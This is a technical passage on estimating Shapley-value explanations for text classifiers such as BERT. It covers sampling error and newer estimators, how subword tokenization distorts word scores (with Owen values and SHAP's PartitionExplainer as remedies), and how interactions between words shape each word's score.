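Comparing runs shows how much the scores vary, but not how far they are from the true Shapley values. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) measures this error on text classifiers with a special mathematical structure, which BERT lacks, that lets near-exact Shapley values be calculated with little computation. For each text, the test divided the largest error on any feature by the text's largest score. Across four collections of texts, the median ratio was 10% to 43% for KernelSHAP and 16% to 84% for a simpler sampling method. The comparison left out long film reviews because they would have needed far more than 1,000 samples each.

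Small sampling budgets remain common. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026), a study of how adjectives affect language models, used 200 KernelSHAP coalitions per question for 100 features. Even with this small budget, the whole study took about 1.4 million model calls. It reports averages over 285 questions, which cancel out much of the sampling noise, and its main conclusions concern adjectives with large effects. For a single question, 200 coalitions would be much weaker evidence.

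### A limit from information theory

A better estimator can get more out of the same model runs, but there may be a point at which no estimator could succeed. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, look for that point with information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over noisy lines. They treat the unknown explanation as the message and each model output as a noisy signal that carries part of it. If the explanation is one of $M$ equally likely candidates, identifying it takes $\log_2 M$ bits. Let $C$ be the largest amount of information, in bits, that one model run can convey on average. The theorem covers cases where $T$ runs would each have to convey more than that:

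$$\frac{\log_2 M}{T} > C \quad\Rightarrow\quad P(\text{error}) \ge 1 - e^{-AT}$$

for some positive constant $A$, whatever the estimator and however it chooses the coalitions.

Suppose exactly five tokens in a text matter and the task is to find them. With 20 tokens, there are 15,504 possible sets of five, so identifying the right one takes 13.9 bits of information. With 40 tokens, there are 658,008 sets, and it takes 19.3 bits. If each run provided half a bit, the shorter text would need at least 28 runs and the longer one at least 39. Estimating every token's score to a fixed precision is harder, and the minimum number of runs then doubles when the number of tokens doubles.

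The theorem assumes a finite list of candidate explanations and noise that is independent between runs. To apply it to KernelSHAP, Karakaya and Ercetin also treat any difference between the model and an additive formula as random Gaussian noise. This fits a BERT classifier poorly, because the classifier always returns the same output for the same coalition and the interactions treated as noise are part of what a Shapley value averages. Running all $2^n$ coalitions gives the exact scores, however strong the interactions are. Karakaya and Ercetin describe Gaussian noise as a worst case that gives a lower bound on capacity, so a real classifier may convey more information per run, and the true minimum number of runs may be lower.

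Their experiments used simulated data and images. In a simulation with twelve inputs, two of which mattered, an exhaustive search through all pairs began to succeed at about the predicted number of runs. A sparse regression like LIME's needed more runs, and an ordinary regression like KernelSHAP's needed the most. In the image test, the model only added up the brightness of the face region in a photograph of an astronaut, plus some noise. They divided the photograph into segments and used 300 runs to find the face. The results were good with well under 150 segments and got much worse as the number of segments approached 300.

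Karakaya and Ercetin suggest that a tokenizer that splits text too finely could make token scores unrecoverable in the same way. They argue by analogy and leave the experiment on text to future work. Their formulas imply a modest amount of computation if only a few tokens matter, as in the example above, and more if every token needs an accurate score.

### When the model's outputs are random

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) presents a method for explaining a language model's response by removing tokens from the prompt and measuring how similar each new response is to the original. A token's score is the average similarity when it is present minus the average when it is missing. This gives every sampled coalition the same weight, so the score need not equal the Shapley value even if the sample covers all coalitions. Horovicz and Goldshmidt acknowledge that the scores may vary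 slightly between runs.

Scores vary between runs partly because each run samples coalitions at random. Language models also usually choose each next token partly at random, so the same shortened prompt can produce different responses. A fine-tuned BERT classifier in normal use doesn't add this randomness, but randomly generated replacements for missing tokens would add some.

*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows how random outputs affect the properties that define the Shapley value. One of these, efficiency, holds because each intermediate coalition's output is added once and subtracted once with equal weight in the total, so it cancels. If the program reruns the model each time, the two outputs may differ and fail to cancel. In the "not good" example, suppose the output for "good" alone is 0.8 when the program computes the score of "not", but 0.6 when it computes the score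 of "good". The scores are then -0.85 and 0.05, which sum to -0.80 instead of -0.70, the output for the phrase.

Naudot and colleagues say that symmetry and the null-player property hold, but only conditionally. Under their null-player property, a token scores zero if adding it to any coalition leaves the observed output unchanged. When outputs are random, this condition may never be met, even for a token that the model doesn't use.

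One remedy is to run each coalition once, store the output and reuse it. This restores all three properties and reduces the number of runs in an exact calculation from $n2^n$ to $2^n$, or from 10,240 to 1,024 for ten players. However, it hides the randomness from the reader, and a second calculation with newly stored outputs can give different scores. Averaging several outputs per coalition makes the scores steadier, but they still may not add up if the program draws new outputs each time it evaluates a coalition. Storing one average per coalition solves both problems but requires more runs than storing a single output.

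Naudot and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini by asking it for a diagnosis from a list of four to ten symptoms. Scores from stored outputs were closer to the full calculation than scores from two methods that use less compute. The first was leave-one-out, and the second calculated Shapley values within a window of three neighbouring symptoms while keeping all the others present. The window method needs only about 64 runs for ten symptoms, but it violates the efficiency and symmetry axioms.

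### Budgets, intervals and exact calculation

The simplest way to reduce sampling error is to use more runs, but halving the error takes four times as many. Yang and colleagues set a rank correlation of 0.40 as the minimum for acceptable stability, and found that reaching it usually took thousands of runs and about half a minute per text.

Permutation sampling also makes it possible to estimate the error without running the model again. If $s$ is the standard deviation of a token's $m$ recorded changes, an approximate 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus $1.96\,s/\sqrt{m}$. To compare two tokens, it is better to subtract one token's change from the other's within each order and calculate the interval from these differences, which accounts for the correlation between the errors. If this interval includes zero, it remains uncertain which token ranks higher.

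A text of 20 tokens has 190 pairs of tokens, so about nine or ten of the 95% intervals can be expected to miss the true difference in scores, even if the intervals are valid. KernelSHAP does not record separate changes for each token, but an analyst can run it with several seeds and examine the spread of the scores. Either way, the interval covers only sampling error, and retraining the classifier could change even the exact scores.

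Short texts do not need sampling, because the model can be run on every coalition to get exact Shapley values. A 13-token text has 8,192 coalitions, about as many as the largest KernelSHAP budget in Yang and colleagues' tests. At the speed they recorded on MNLI, running the model on all of them would take about a minute and a half. In the earlier example with $\sigma = 0.2$, sampling 800 orders of a 13-token text would take about 10,400 runs and still leave some sampling error. Using phrases or sentences as players instead of tokens reduces the number of coalitions, which can make exact calculation practical for longer texts.

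### Paired samples and newer estimators

Paired sampling gets more from the same budget. Whenever the program draws a coalition $S$, it also runs the model on the complement, which contains exactly the tokens that $S$ leaves out. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why this works. They split the value function into two parts, and prove that the Shapley values depend only on the odd part:

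$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(S) - v(N \setminus S)\right]$$

For "not good", the odd part is 0.35 with no tokens, -0.5 with "not", 0.5 with "good" and -0.35 with both. Adding "good" changes it by $0.5 - 0.35 = 0.15$ if "good" joins first and by $-0.35 + 0.5 = 0.15$ if it joins second. Either order therefore gives the exact score, whereas the original outputs gave 0.8 or -0.5 depending on the order.

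In longer texts, pairing removes the error from interactions between two tokens but not from all interactions among three or more, such as "not", "very" and "good". Pairing also works in permutation sampling if the program follows each order with its reverse. Musco and Witter (2024) found in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* that pairing reduced the squared error on tabular data by a factor of about four or more. The SHAP library's KernelSHAP uses pairing and avoids drawing the same coalition twice. Yang and colleagues used the Captum library instead and describe plain random sampling, so the SHAP library's version might have given more stable rankings on their texts.

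Musco and Witter's own method, Leverage SHAP, changes how often KernelSHAP draws each coalition size. It makes all sizes equally likely, then adjusts the weights in the regression to compensate. For 20 tokens, coalitions of one make up 5% of the draws instead of 15%. On eight tabular datasets, this roughly halved the error of the SHAP library's version. They also proved that a number of runs that grows only slightly faster than $n$ is enough for

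$$\|\tilde\phi - \phi\|^2 \le \epsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2$$

with high probability. Here $\tilde\phi$ is the list of estimated scores, $\phi$ the list of true ones, and $\epsilon$ a tolerance that shrinks with more runs. The number $\gamma$ measures how badly the best additive formula fits the model, so the guarantee is weaker for texts whose words interact strongly. Nor does it promise that the tokens will be in the right order.

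Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, use a more flexible formula than a sum. They train a simple model $f$, such as a set of decision trees, to predict the outputs for the sampled coalitions. Programs can calculate the exact Shapley values of such trees quickly. By additivity,

$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(f) + \phi_i(v - f)$$

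so only the scores of the remaining errors, $v - f$, still need sampling. If $f$ predicts well, these errors are small and so is the noise. To avoid a systematic error, the method tests $f$ on coalitions that it did not see in training. With 40 runs per feature on eight tabular datasets, the tree version had an average squared error 11 times lower than permutation sampling, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP. With very small budgets the trees have too little to learn from, and KernelSHAP does better.

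Fumagalli and colleagues' comparison included a text with 14 players, classified by DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. With 1,440 model runs, the mean squared error was 0.00062 for permutation sampling, 0.000077 for Leverage SHAP, 0.000046 for their own OddSHAP, which fits only the odd part, and 0.000031 for the regression-adjusted method. The highest and lowest figures correspond to root mean squared errors of 0.025 and 0.006. The error in permutation sampling would hide a gap of 0.02 between two tokens, but the best method would probably show it. However, 1,440 runs cover 9% of all coalitions of 14 players, and no practical budget could cover that share for a long review. The comparison also reports squared errors rather than rank stability.

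*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, November 2026) introduced an estimator that uses earlier outputs to choose which coalitions to run next. It fits a statistical model of the value function to those outputs, then runs the pair of coalitions that should be most informative about the Shapley values. The statistical model also gives an uncertainty for every score, which is only as reliable as the model's assumptions. Over 14 tasks combined, ShapleyOG had the lowest error at every budget. Its lead was smaller on the one language task, film reviews with 14 players, where its average rank among seven estimators was 2.9 with 256 runs and 1.7 with 8,192.

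Choosing the coalitions also takes time. Rundel and colleagues found that ShapleyOG is worth the extra computation when a model run takes at least 0.1 seconds, while OddSHAP is faster at 0.01 seconds. Yang and colleagues' BERT runs took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds each on an A100, so ShapleyOG is better suited to slower models.

### Predicting the scores with another model

Yang and colleagues trained a second BERT model to predict token scores, using thousands of texts that they had scored with 25 random orders each. This is an amortized model, because the computation needed to prepare it is spread over all later explanations. It explains a text in less than 50 milliseconds without sampling, so it always gives the same text the same scores. About 5,000 training texts were enough for good results on Yelp, but scoring them at 184 seconds each takes one A100 almost eleven days, and each new classifier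 needs its own amortized model.

The amortized model gives the same scores on every run, but those scores can still be wrong. Yang and colleagues compared them with scores from 25 orders because they could not compute exact values. The rank correlation was 0.61 on Yelp and 0.42 on MNLI, compared with 0.51 and 0.60 for KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples. When they retrained the model on the same MNLI data with different random starting weights, the two versions had a correlation of 0.77, much higher than the model's correlation with the scores it was meant to predict. Part of that gap comes from noise in the reference scores, since two runs with 25 orders had a correlation of only 0.75 on MNLI.

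An amortized model may miss words that were rare in its training texts, and repeated runs can't reveal this kind of error. Yang and colleagues therefore also used the model's predictions as a starting point for permutation sampling. With two orders per text, starting from the predictions raised the correlation with the reference from 0.41 to 0.47 on MNLI and from 0.52 to 0.64 on Yelp. With five orders, the gain was only 0.02 on each dataset.

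## How splitting words into subwords changes their scores

Even exact Shapley values depend on where the tokenizer cuts the words. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) gives the example "My grandpa went to Himalayas and saw a", in which a tokenizer splits "Himalayas" into "Himal" and "ayas". A token-level method gives each piece its own score, but most readers want one score for the word. Adding the two scores can give a different result from scoring "Himalayas" as a single player, even though the scores for the whole text add up to the same total either way.

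### Splitting a word changes the game

Suppose a classifier detects texts about mountain trips. For the text "Himalayas trek", it returns 1 if both words are present and 0 otherwise. If the players are words, each has a Shapley value of 1/2, because the word added second raises the output from 0 to 1, and each word is second in half of the orderings.

With tokens as players, the program must also run the classifier on texts that contain only one piece of "Himalayas". The classifier may need both pieces to recognise the word, or either may be enough. The table shows which token raises the output to 1 in each of the six possible orders.

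| Order of joining | Classifier needs both pieces | Either piece is enough |
|---|---|---|
| "Himal", "ayas", "trek" | "trek" | "trek" |
| "ayas", "Himal", "trek" | "trek" | "trek" |
| "trek", "Himal", "ayas" | "ayas" | "Himal" |
| "trek", "ayas", "Himal" | "Himal" | "ayas" |
| "Himal", "trek", "ayas" | "ayas" | "trek" |
| "ayas", "trek", "Himal" | "Himal" | "trek" |

If the classifier needs both pieces, they get the credit in four of the six orders, or 2/3 in total. If either piece is enough, they get it in only two, or 1/3. The difference comes entirely from the two orders in which "trek" joins between the pieces, which cannot occur when whole words are the players.

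The same reasoning works for a word of $k$ pieces when the classifier needs at least $j$ of them. "Trek" gets the credit if at least $j$ pieces joined before it. The number that joined before it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $k$, so this happens with probability $(k+1-j)/(k+1)$. The pieces together get the rest:

$$\sum_{\text{pieces}} \phi_i = \frac{j}{k+1}$$

The pieces' Shapley values sum to $k/(k+1)$ if the classifier needs every piece and $1/(k+1)$ if any one is enough. With four pieces, the totals are 4/5 and 1/5, although the unsplit word's Shapley value is 1/2. Splitting can also leave the total unchanged. If "Himal" alone is enough to identify the mountains and "ayas" has no effect on the classifier's output, then "ayas" is a null player and "Himal" gets the full 1/2.

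When a game needs every player, two players who bargain as one get a smaller share than the two would get in total by bargaining separately. This is known as the Harsanyi paradox. It applies to "Himal" and "ayas" when the classifier needs both of them and one other token. Scored separately, the two subwords together get 2/3 of the credit, but scored as one word they get 1/2.

Any value function is a sum of interactions, one for each group of tokens $T$, and the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the tokens in its group. When tokens are the players, a word $B$ therefore gets the share $|T \cap B|/|T|$, where $|T \cap B|$ is the number of its pieces in $T$. When words are the players, each word with at least one piece in $T$ gets the share $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of such words. The two shares are equal if $T$ contains the same number of pieces from each of these words.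 Otherwise, splitting gives words with more pieces in $T$ a larger share than words with fewer. A larger share raises a word's score if the interaction is positive and lowers it if the interaction is negative.

Summing subword scores is exact for a linear classifier because it has no interactions. In a transformer, attention can combine "Himal" and "ayas" into a representation of the mountains, which then interacts with "trek", and interactions like this make the sum wrong. The choice of replacement for a removed subword also matters. A BERT model given "Himal" followed by a mask may be able to predict the missing piece, which brings it closer to the case where either piece alone is enough.

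### Sums, means and maxima

The sum at least preserves the total. The scores of "Himalayas" and "trek" still add up to 1 in both cases, as efficiency requires.

Amara and colleagues suggest giving the tokens of a word their average importance. If this average is used as the word's score, the scores violate efficiency. When the classifier needs both pieces, "Himalayas" gets 1/3 and "trek" gets 1/3, so a third of the output is not assigned to any word. Averaging also lowers a word's score when some of its pieces have no effect. If "scroll" scores 0.5 and "ing" scores 0, the mean for "scrolling" is 0.25, although the word's own Shapley value is 0.5. A synonym with the same effect that is a single token would score twice as much.

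Taking the maximum avoids that penalty but fails when the pieces have opposite signs. Suppose a tokenizer splits "uninteresting" into "un" and "interesting", and the classifier returns the same outputs as for "not good" in the earlier example. The pieces then score -0.85 and +0.15. The maximum is +0.15, which makes a negative word look positive. Taking the score with the largest absolute value gives -0.85, which has the right sign but overstates the word's effect of -0.7.

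A different way of averaging over coalitions makes the sum correct for words of two pieces. The Banzhaf value, one of the alternatives that Naudot and colleagues review, gives every coalition the same weight:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

"Himal" and "ayas" each have a Banzhaf value of 1/4 whether the classifier needs both pieces or only one, so they sum to 1/2 in either case, the same as the unsplit word. Game theorists call this property 2-efficiency. It does not extend to three pieces. If the classifier needs all three, they get 1/8 each, or 3/8 in total. Banzhaf values also fail ordinary efficiency, which would require all the tokens' scores to sum to 1 here. The three tokens of "Himalayas trek" sum to 3/4 if the classifier needs both pieces of "Himalayas" and 5/4 if it needs only one.

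### Words as players

The direct solution is to make each word a player and never show the classifier half of one. Amara and colleagues propose this for future SHAP-based methods, but Kokalj, Škrlj and colleagues (2021), in *BERT meets Shapley*, had already done it for BERT classifiers. Their method, TransSHAP, places a layer of code between KernelSHAP and the model:

1. It splits the text into words, selected punctuation marks and emojis, and gives each distinct fragment a number.
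2. KernelSHAP treats the list of numbers as a row of a table and replaces some of them.
3. The code turns the altered list back into text, and BERT's tokenizer splits that text into subwords.
4. The classifier returns its class probabilities, which KernelSHAP uses to score the original fragments.

TransSHAP runs the tokenizer after replacing words, so KernelSHAP works only with whole words. TransSHAP chooses the replacements by randomly sampling words, which Kokalj and colleagues warn can produce ungrammatical or unintelligible sentences. They planned to have a language model choose better replacements. TransSHAP therefore solves the problem of split words, but it can still give the classifier unfamiliar inputs.

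The TransSHAP paper demonstrates the method on a classifier that sorts tweets into positive, negative and neutral with an accuracy of 66.6%. In one tweet, "hate" counted strongly towards the negative class and "lol" slightly against it. The paper also reports a survey of 38 people, mostly researchers and doctoral students, who compared charts from TransSHAP, LIME and SHAP. They rated the layout of TransSHAP's chart highest, at 3.66 out of 5, but more of them ranked LIME first overall. The survey tested how the scores were presented and did not compare word scores with sums of subword scores, so it does not show how much the two differ in practice.

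Treating whole words as players also requires deciding how many mask tokens should replace each word. Replacing "Himalayas" with one mask token moves every later token one place to the left. Replacing it with two keeps the positions but reveals that the missing word has two pieces, which can help BERT guess it. Both choices give "Himalayas" a single score, but the two scores may differ.

### Owen values

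Owen values, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, can give each word a correct score and divide that score among its subwords. Like Shapley values, they average each subword's marginal contribution over the orders in which subwords can join the input, but they include only orders in which the members of each group join one after another. If each word is a group, "trek" can never join between "Himal" and "ayas".

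That leaves the first four orders in the table above. The pieces of "Himalayas" get the credit in two of them, whether the classifier needs both pieces or only one of them, so the word gets 1/2 and each piece gets 1/4.

Naudot and colleagues give the general formula. Let $m$ be the number of words, $W$ the word that contains token $i$, and $|W|$ its number of pieces. For each set $T$ of other words, let $Q_T$ be all the tokens in those words. Then

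$$\omega_i = \sum_{T}\;\sum_{K \subseteq W \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(m-|T|-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{|K|!\,(|W|-|K|-1)!}{|W|!}\left[v(Q_T \cup K \cup \{i\}) - v(Q_T \cup K)\right]$$

The first fraction is the usual Shapley weight among words, and the second is the Shapley weight among the pieces of one word. For a fixed $T$, the inner sum is the Shapley value of piece $i$ in a small game among the pieces of $W$. By efficiency, the pieces of that small game share exactly $v(Q_T \cup W) - v(Q_T)$, which is the change when the whole word joins. Adding up over all sets $T$ gives

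$$\sum_{i \in W}\omega_i = \sum_{T}\frac{|T|!\,(m-|T|-1)!}{m!}\left[v(Q_T \cup W) - v(Q_T)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the Shapley value of $W$ when words are the players. Game theorists call this equality the quotient-game property, after the "quotient game" in which each group acts as one player. Summed Owen values are therefore correct word scores for any classifier, provided both calculations use the same replacement for a missing word.

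| Score for "Himalayas" | Classifier needs both pieces | Either piece is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of Shapley values | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Mean of Shapley values | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Maximum of Shapley values | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Word as one player | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Sum of Owen values | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Owen values do not preserve symmetry between tokens in different words. When the classifier needs all three tokens, each has the same effect on every coalition, but "trek" gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. This is an advantage for word scores, since the grouping is meant to stop a word from gaining or losing credit because of how many pieces it has.

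Dividing a word's score among its pieces also takes more model runs than scoring whole words. If three words in a 14-word text are split into three pieces each, the text has 20 tokens. Calculating exact scores for it takes about 16,000 runs with words as players, 164,000 for Owen values and more than a million for ordinary token scores.

### The token tree in the SHAP library

People who use the SHAP library on text often get values of this kind without asking for them. The code walk-through *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记* shows what happens when a user passes a ready-made sentiment classifier to the library. The library uses the classifier's own tokenizer to decide what to hide, arranges the tokens in a tree and runs the PartitionExplainer procedure.

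According to SHAP's documentation, PartitionExplainer computes Shapley values recursively through a hierarchy, which produces Owen values. At the top of the hierarchy, the program splits the text into two halves and divides the total credit between them as two players. It then splits each half in two and divides that half's credit the same way, continuing down to single tokens. At each step, it averages each half's effect with the other half present and with it absent. The documentation's *Simple California Demo 2.0* notebook uses the name "binary Winter values" for the results. Winter values extend Owen values from one level of groups to several.

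The main benefit is speed. Each level of a balanced tree has twice as many groups as the level above, and twice as many contexts in which to test each group. The number of model runs therefore quadruples with each level and reaches about $n^2$ at the bottom. For 64 tokens, that is roughly 4,000 runs instead of $2^{64}$.

The tree solves the subword problem if it joins a word's pieces to each other before joining them to other words. According to the documentation, a group always gets the credit it would have had as a single unit. If "Himal" and "ayas" form a group, "Himalayas" gets 1/2 whether the classifier needs both "Himalayas" and "trek" or either word is enough. If the tree first joins "ayas" with "trek", the allowed orders change, and the pieces of "Himalayas" add up to 3/4 when the classifier needs both words and 1/4 when either is enough. Both results are further from 1/2 than the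 sums of ordinary Shapley values. Before summing subword scores from this explainer, an analyst should check that each word forms a complete branch of the tree.

Even when words are kept intact, the tree affects their scores. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if "not", "very" and "good" are all present, and 0 otherwise. With words as players and without a tree, each word gets 1/3. If a tree joins "very" and "good" first, "not" gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each.

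The scores also depend on how many model evaluations the program is allowed. According to an older version of the documentation for SHAP's *Partition explainer*, the procedure often stops before it reaches single tokens and leaves the credit with a larger group. The documentation describes this as suitable for text, where it makes sense to credit a continuous stretch. But the tokens in that group then share the credit without being tested separately, so equal scores for neighbouring tokens may just mean that the program stopped early.

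SHAP's sentiment example, *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, calls the output "word-level importance". This is accurate for the many common words that have their own token. For other words, SHAP hides and scores the pieces the tokenizer produces.

### How recent studies combine subword scores

Adding up subword scores to get a score for the whole word remains common. In *Explaining News Bias Detection*, Ghosh (2025) compared two transformer classifiers that label sentences from news articles as biased or not biased. Ghosh computed a SHAP score for every token, used the tokenizer's boundary markers to group the tokens into words, and summed the scores in each word. Ghosh chose the sum because it preserves additivity, and ranked the words by their average absolute score across the dataset.

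The highest-ranked words for one classifier included "boasted", "bloated" and "antisemitic", and for the other "heartlessness", "flippantly" and "antisemitic". Tokenizers tend to split rare words, so some of these words probably had several pieces. Under ordinary Shapley values, such a word could rank higher or lower than it would as a single player. Its rank can also depend on whether the pieces' scores are added before or after taking absolute values. If a word's two pieces score -0.85 and +0.15, adding first means the word contributes 0.7 to the average, whereas adding the absolute values would give 1.0.

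Ghosh presents the ordinary Shapley formula but uses the SHAP library's text explainer. If that explainer ran with its default settings, it computed the scores using a tree of tokens, and the summed subword scores may be closer to correct word scores than the formula suggests. Studies that sum subword scores should therefore report both the explainer and the rule for combining scores.

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* identifies unsafe words by matching tokens to words by character position and adding up the scores of all tokens that overlap each word. This rule would count a token's score twice if the token overlapped two words. A word is considered unsafe if its sum exceeds a threshold, which is chosen to give the best results on separate development data.

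When a threshold is applied to the scores, a small distortion can change whether a word passes. With a threshold of 0.4, "Himalayas" would pass if its subword scores summed to 2/3 and fail if they summed to 1/3, although the Shapley value of the whole word is 1/2 in both cases.

On one collection of prompts, the summed SHAP scores agreed poorly with word labels written by GPT-4o-mini. The F1 score, which is 100 for perfect agreement, was 41 for the smaller classifier and 46 for the larger one. Models trained on such labels reached 77 and 80. The summing rule can explain little of this gap, because the trained models learned directly from labels of the same kind, whereas SHAP's only adjustable setting was a threshold. A test of the rule would keep the classifier and labels fixed and compare the summed subword scores with Shapley values computed using whole words as players.

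### When a subword has a meaning of its own

Combining the pieces can also hide useful information. In "uninteresting", the prefix "un" reverses the meaning of "interesting", and separate scores for the two can show whether the classifier responds to that reversal. Linguists call negation by a prefix or suffix, such as "un-" or "-less", affixal negation.

*Revisiting subword tokenization* (Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2024) tested how often tokenizers keep such an affix as a separate token, using 2,089 English words with negative affixes. BERT's tokenizer splits "anticlinal", a term from geology, into "anti", "clin" and "al", which keeps the affix. RoBERTa's produces "antic", "l" and "inal", and Llama-2's produces "ant", "ic", "l" and "inal". Flan-T5's tokenizer did best, keeping the affix in 75% of the words. In most failures, the affix was inside a longer token, as in RoBERTa's "antic".

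They also fine-tuned five smaller models to decide whether a word contains a negation, training on 80% of the words and testing on the rest.

| Model | Words whose affix is a separate token | Accuracy at recognising negation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 52% | 95% |
| RoBERTa | 61% | 95% |
| GPT-2 | 61% | 94% |
| XLNet | 71% | 93% |
| ALBERT | 74% | 95% |

BERT's tokenizer kept the fewest affixes, yet BERT was as accurate as any of the other models. These models can evidently learn that a word is negative without a token for the negative part. The classifier may therefore still account for the negation when an affix is missing or oddly cut, even though token scores cannot show it separately.

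Where the tokenizer split a word made some difference for larger models. When Truong and colleagues wrote negated words with a hyphen, as in "un-intended", Llama-2's tokenizer kept the affix intact in 98% of them instead of 66%, and the model's accuracy on these words rose from 77% to 96%. The hyphen also makes the prefix more visible, so better tokenization may not explain the whole improvement.

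Truong and colleagues then used Integrated Gradients to score individual tokens in the largest version of Flan-T5. This method adds up how sensitive the output is to each token as the input changes from a neutral baseline to the actual text. When the model had to judge a word's sentiment, negative affixes that turned a positive or neutral root into a negative word got high scores. When it had to say whether the word contained a negation, the scores showed no clear pattern.

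The study's scores are not Shapley values, and Flan-T5 answered through prompts instead of a fine-tuned classification layer. The study supports the idea that a subword's score can be meaningful, but it doesn't show how often Shapley values for affixes are meaningful in BERT classifiers.

Tokens are also an unreliable guide to whether a word contains an affix. Flan-T5's tokenizer splits "unidirectional" so that it begins with "un", which does not signal negation there. Some tokenizers begin "illogical" with "ill", and a negative score for that token could be misread as a response to the meaning "sick". In a test of 330 words that began or ended with such misleading tokens, Flan-T5 still correctly classified 96% as not negated, which suggests that it also used the other tokens in the word. The score for "un" then depends on what follows it, so averaging that score over many words would mix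 cases where "un" is a prefix with cases where the word just happens to start with those letters.

A subword score is easiest to interpret when the piece is a real prefix, suffix or root and the classifier responds to it in the same way across several words. An analyst could check for this consistency by comparing the scores of "un" in "uninteresting", "unhelpful" and "unclear". For pieces like "Himal" and "ayas", the smallest unit with a meaning a reader can check is the whole word, "Himalayas".

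### Comparing tokenizers and languages

Suppose two classifiers give the same output for every combination of whole words, but the first one's tokenizer keeps "Himalayas" whole and the second one's splits it in two. If the second classifier needs both pieces, the word scores 1/2 in the first explanation and 2/3 in the second. A reader might conclude that the second classifier relies more on place names, although the two differ only in how they respond to half a word.

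Lists of the most important tokens are even harder to compare. A word split into three tokens can take three of the top five places, or drop out of the list because its credit is divided among them. Rank correlation requires both lists to contain the same items, and different tokenizers produce different tokens. Studies that compare explanation methods on one model can avoid this problem by using the same tokens throughout. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) did this in its deletion tests, ranking and removing subword tokens for every method, although its own method can also score words.

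To compare two classifiers, the analyst can define the words once, independently of either tokenizer, and use them as players for both. Absent words should also be handled the same way for both. Deleting a word gives both classifiers the same text, whereas the meaning of a mask token depends on each model's training. With these precautions, differences in scores reflect differences in how the classifiers respond to the same texts.

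The same problem is larger in languages other than English, because a tokenizer trained mostly on English usually splits their words into more pieces. This adds players, so single-token scores tend to shrink and sampling needs more model runs. Uneven splitting also shifts credit between words. In a text that mixes languages, for example, an English word may stay whole while the word beside it is split into four pieces.

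Splitting every word into the same number of pieces does not remove the distortion. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 only when two words are both present, and each word is split into two pieces. If the output requires both pieces of each word, or at least one piece of each, each word's total score is 1/2. But if it requires both pieces of the first word and at least one piece of the second, the first word's total is 5/6 and the second's is 1/6. The average number of tokens per word is therefore not enough to correct the scores.

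Using words as players works less well for comparing explanations across languages than across tokenizers. Chinese does not put spaces between words, and Vietnamese puts them between syllables, so a separate program has to decide where the words are, and two such programs can divide the same sentence into different players. Even where word boundaries are clear, two languages may use different numbers of words for the same thing. "Mountain hike" is two players in English, but the German "Bergwanderung" is one, so the German word may receive the credit that is divided between two words in English.

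The calculations above show how far a summed score can be from a word's own Shapley value, but not how often it is that far off in real classifiers. Kokalj and colleagues did not compare the two, and Truong and colleagues studied only English and a different kind of score. An experiment could make the comparison by scoring a set of translated texts with one multilingual classifier, first with tokens as players and then with words. Using short texts would make it practical to compute exact values and avoid sampling noise. Grouping the differences between the two scores by language and by number of pieces per word would show where summing is accurate enough.

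## How surrounding words change a token's score

Scoring whole words removes the effect of how the tokenizer splits them, but a word's score still depends on the other words in the text. In the "not good" example, the classifier returns 0.8 for "good" alone, but the word's exact Shapley value in the phrase is 0.15. More sampling cannot remove this difference, because it comes from the interaction between the two words.

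### Separate effects and interactions

On its own, "not" changes the output by -0.2 and "good" changes it by 0.8. If these effects simply added up, the phrase would score 0.6. It scores -0.7, so the interaction between the words is -0.7 - 0.6 = -1.3. The Shapley value gives each word its separate effect plus half of the interaction:

$$\phi_{\text{not}} = -0.2 - 0.65 = -0.85, \qquad \phi_{\text{good}} = 0.8 - 0.65 = 0.15$$

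The Shapley formula splits the interaction between "not" and "good" equally, because the interaction has the same value whichever word is added last. It does this even though, in ordinary grammar, only "not" changes the meaning of the other word, by reversing it.

The interaction cannot be inferred from the two scores. A classifier that returned -0.85 for "not", 0.15 for "good" and -0.7 for both together would have the same Shapley values but no interaction.

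Longer texts also have interactions among three or more words. The interaction of a group $T$ is what remains of its output after subtracting the output for the empty text and the effects of all smaller groups inside it:

$$m(T) = \sum_{U \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|U|}\,v(U)$$

For a single token, $m$ is the token's separate effect. As with subwords, the Shapley value divides each interaction equally within its group:

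$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{|T|}$$

Suppose the same classifier also returns 0.1 for "very", -0.1 for "not very", 1.2 for "very good" and -0.6 for "not very good". "Very" strengthens "good", so these two words have an interaction of 0.3. "Not" and "very" have none. The three words together have an interaction of -0.3, which cancels the strengthening when "not" is present. The score of "good" then depends on the phrase:

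| Part of the score of "good" | "very good" | "not good" | "not very good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effect | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Half of the interaction with "very" | 0.15 | | 0.15 |
| Half of the interaction with "not" | | -0.65 | -0.65 |
| A third of the three-word interaction | | | -0.10 |
| Shapley value | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

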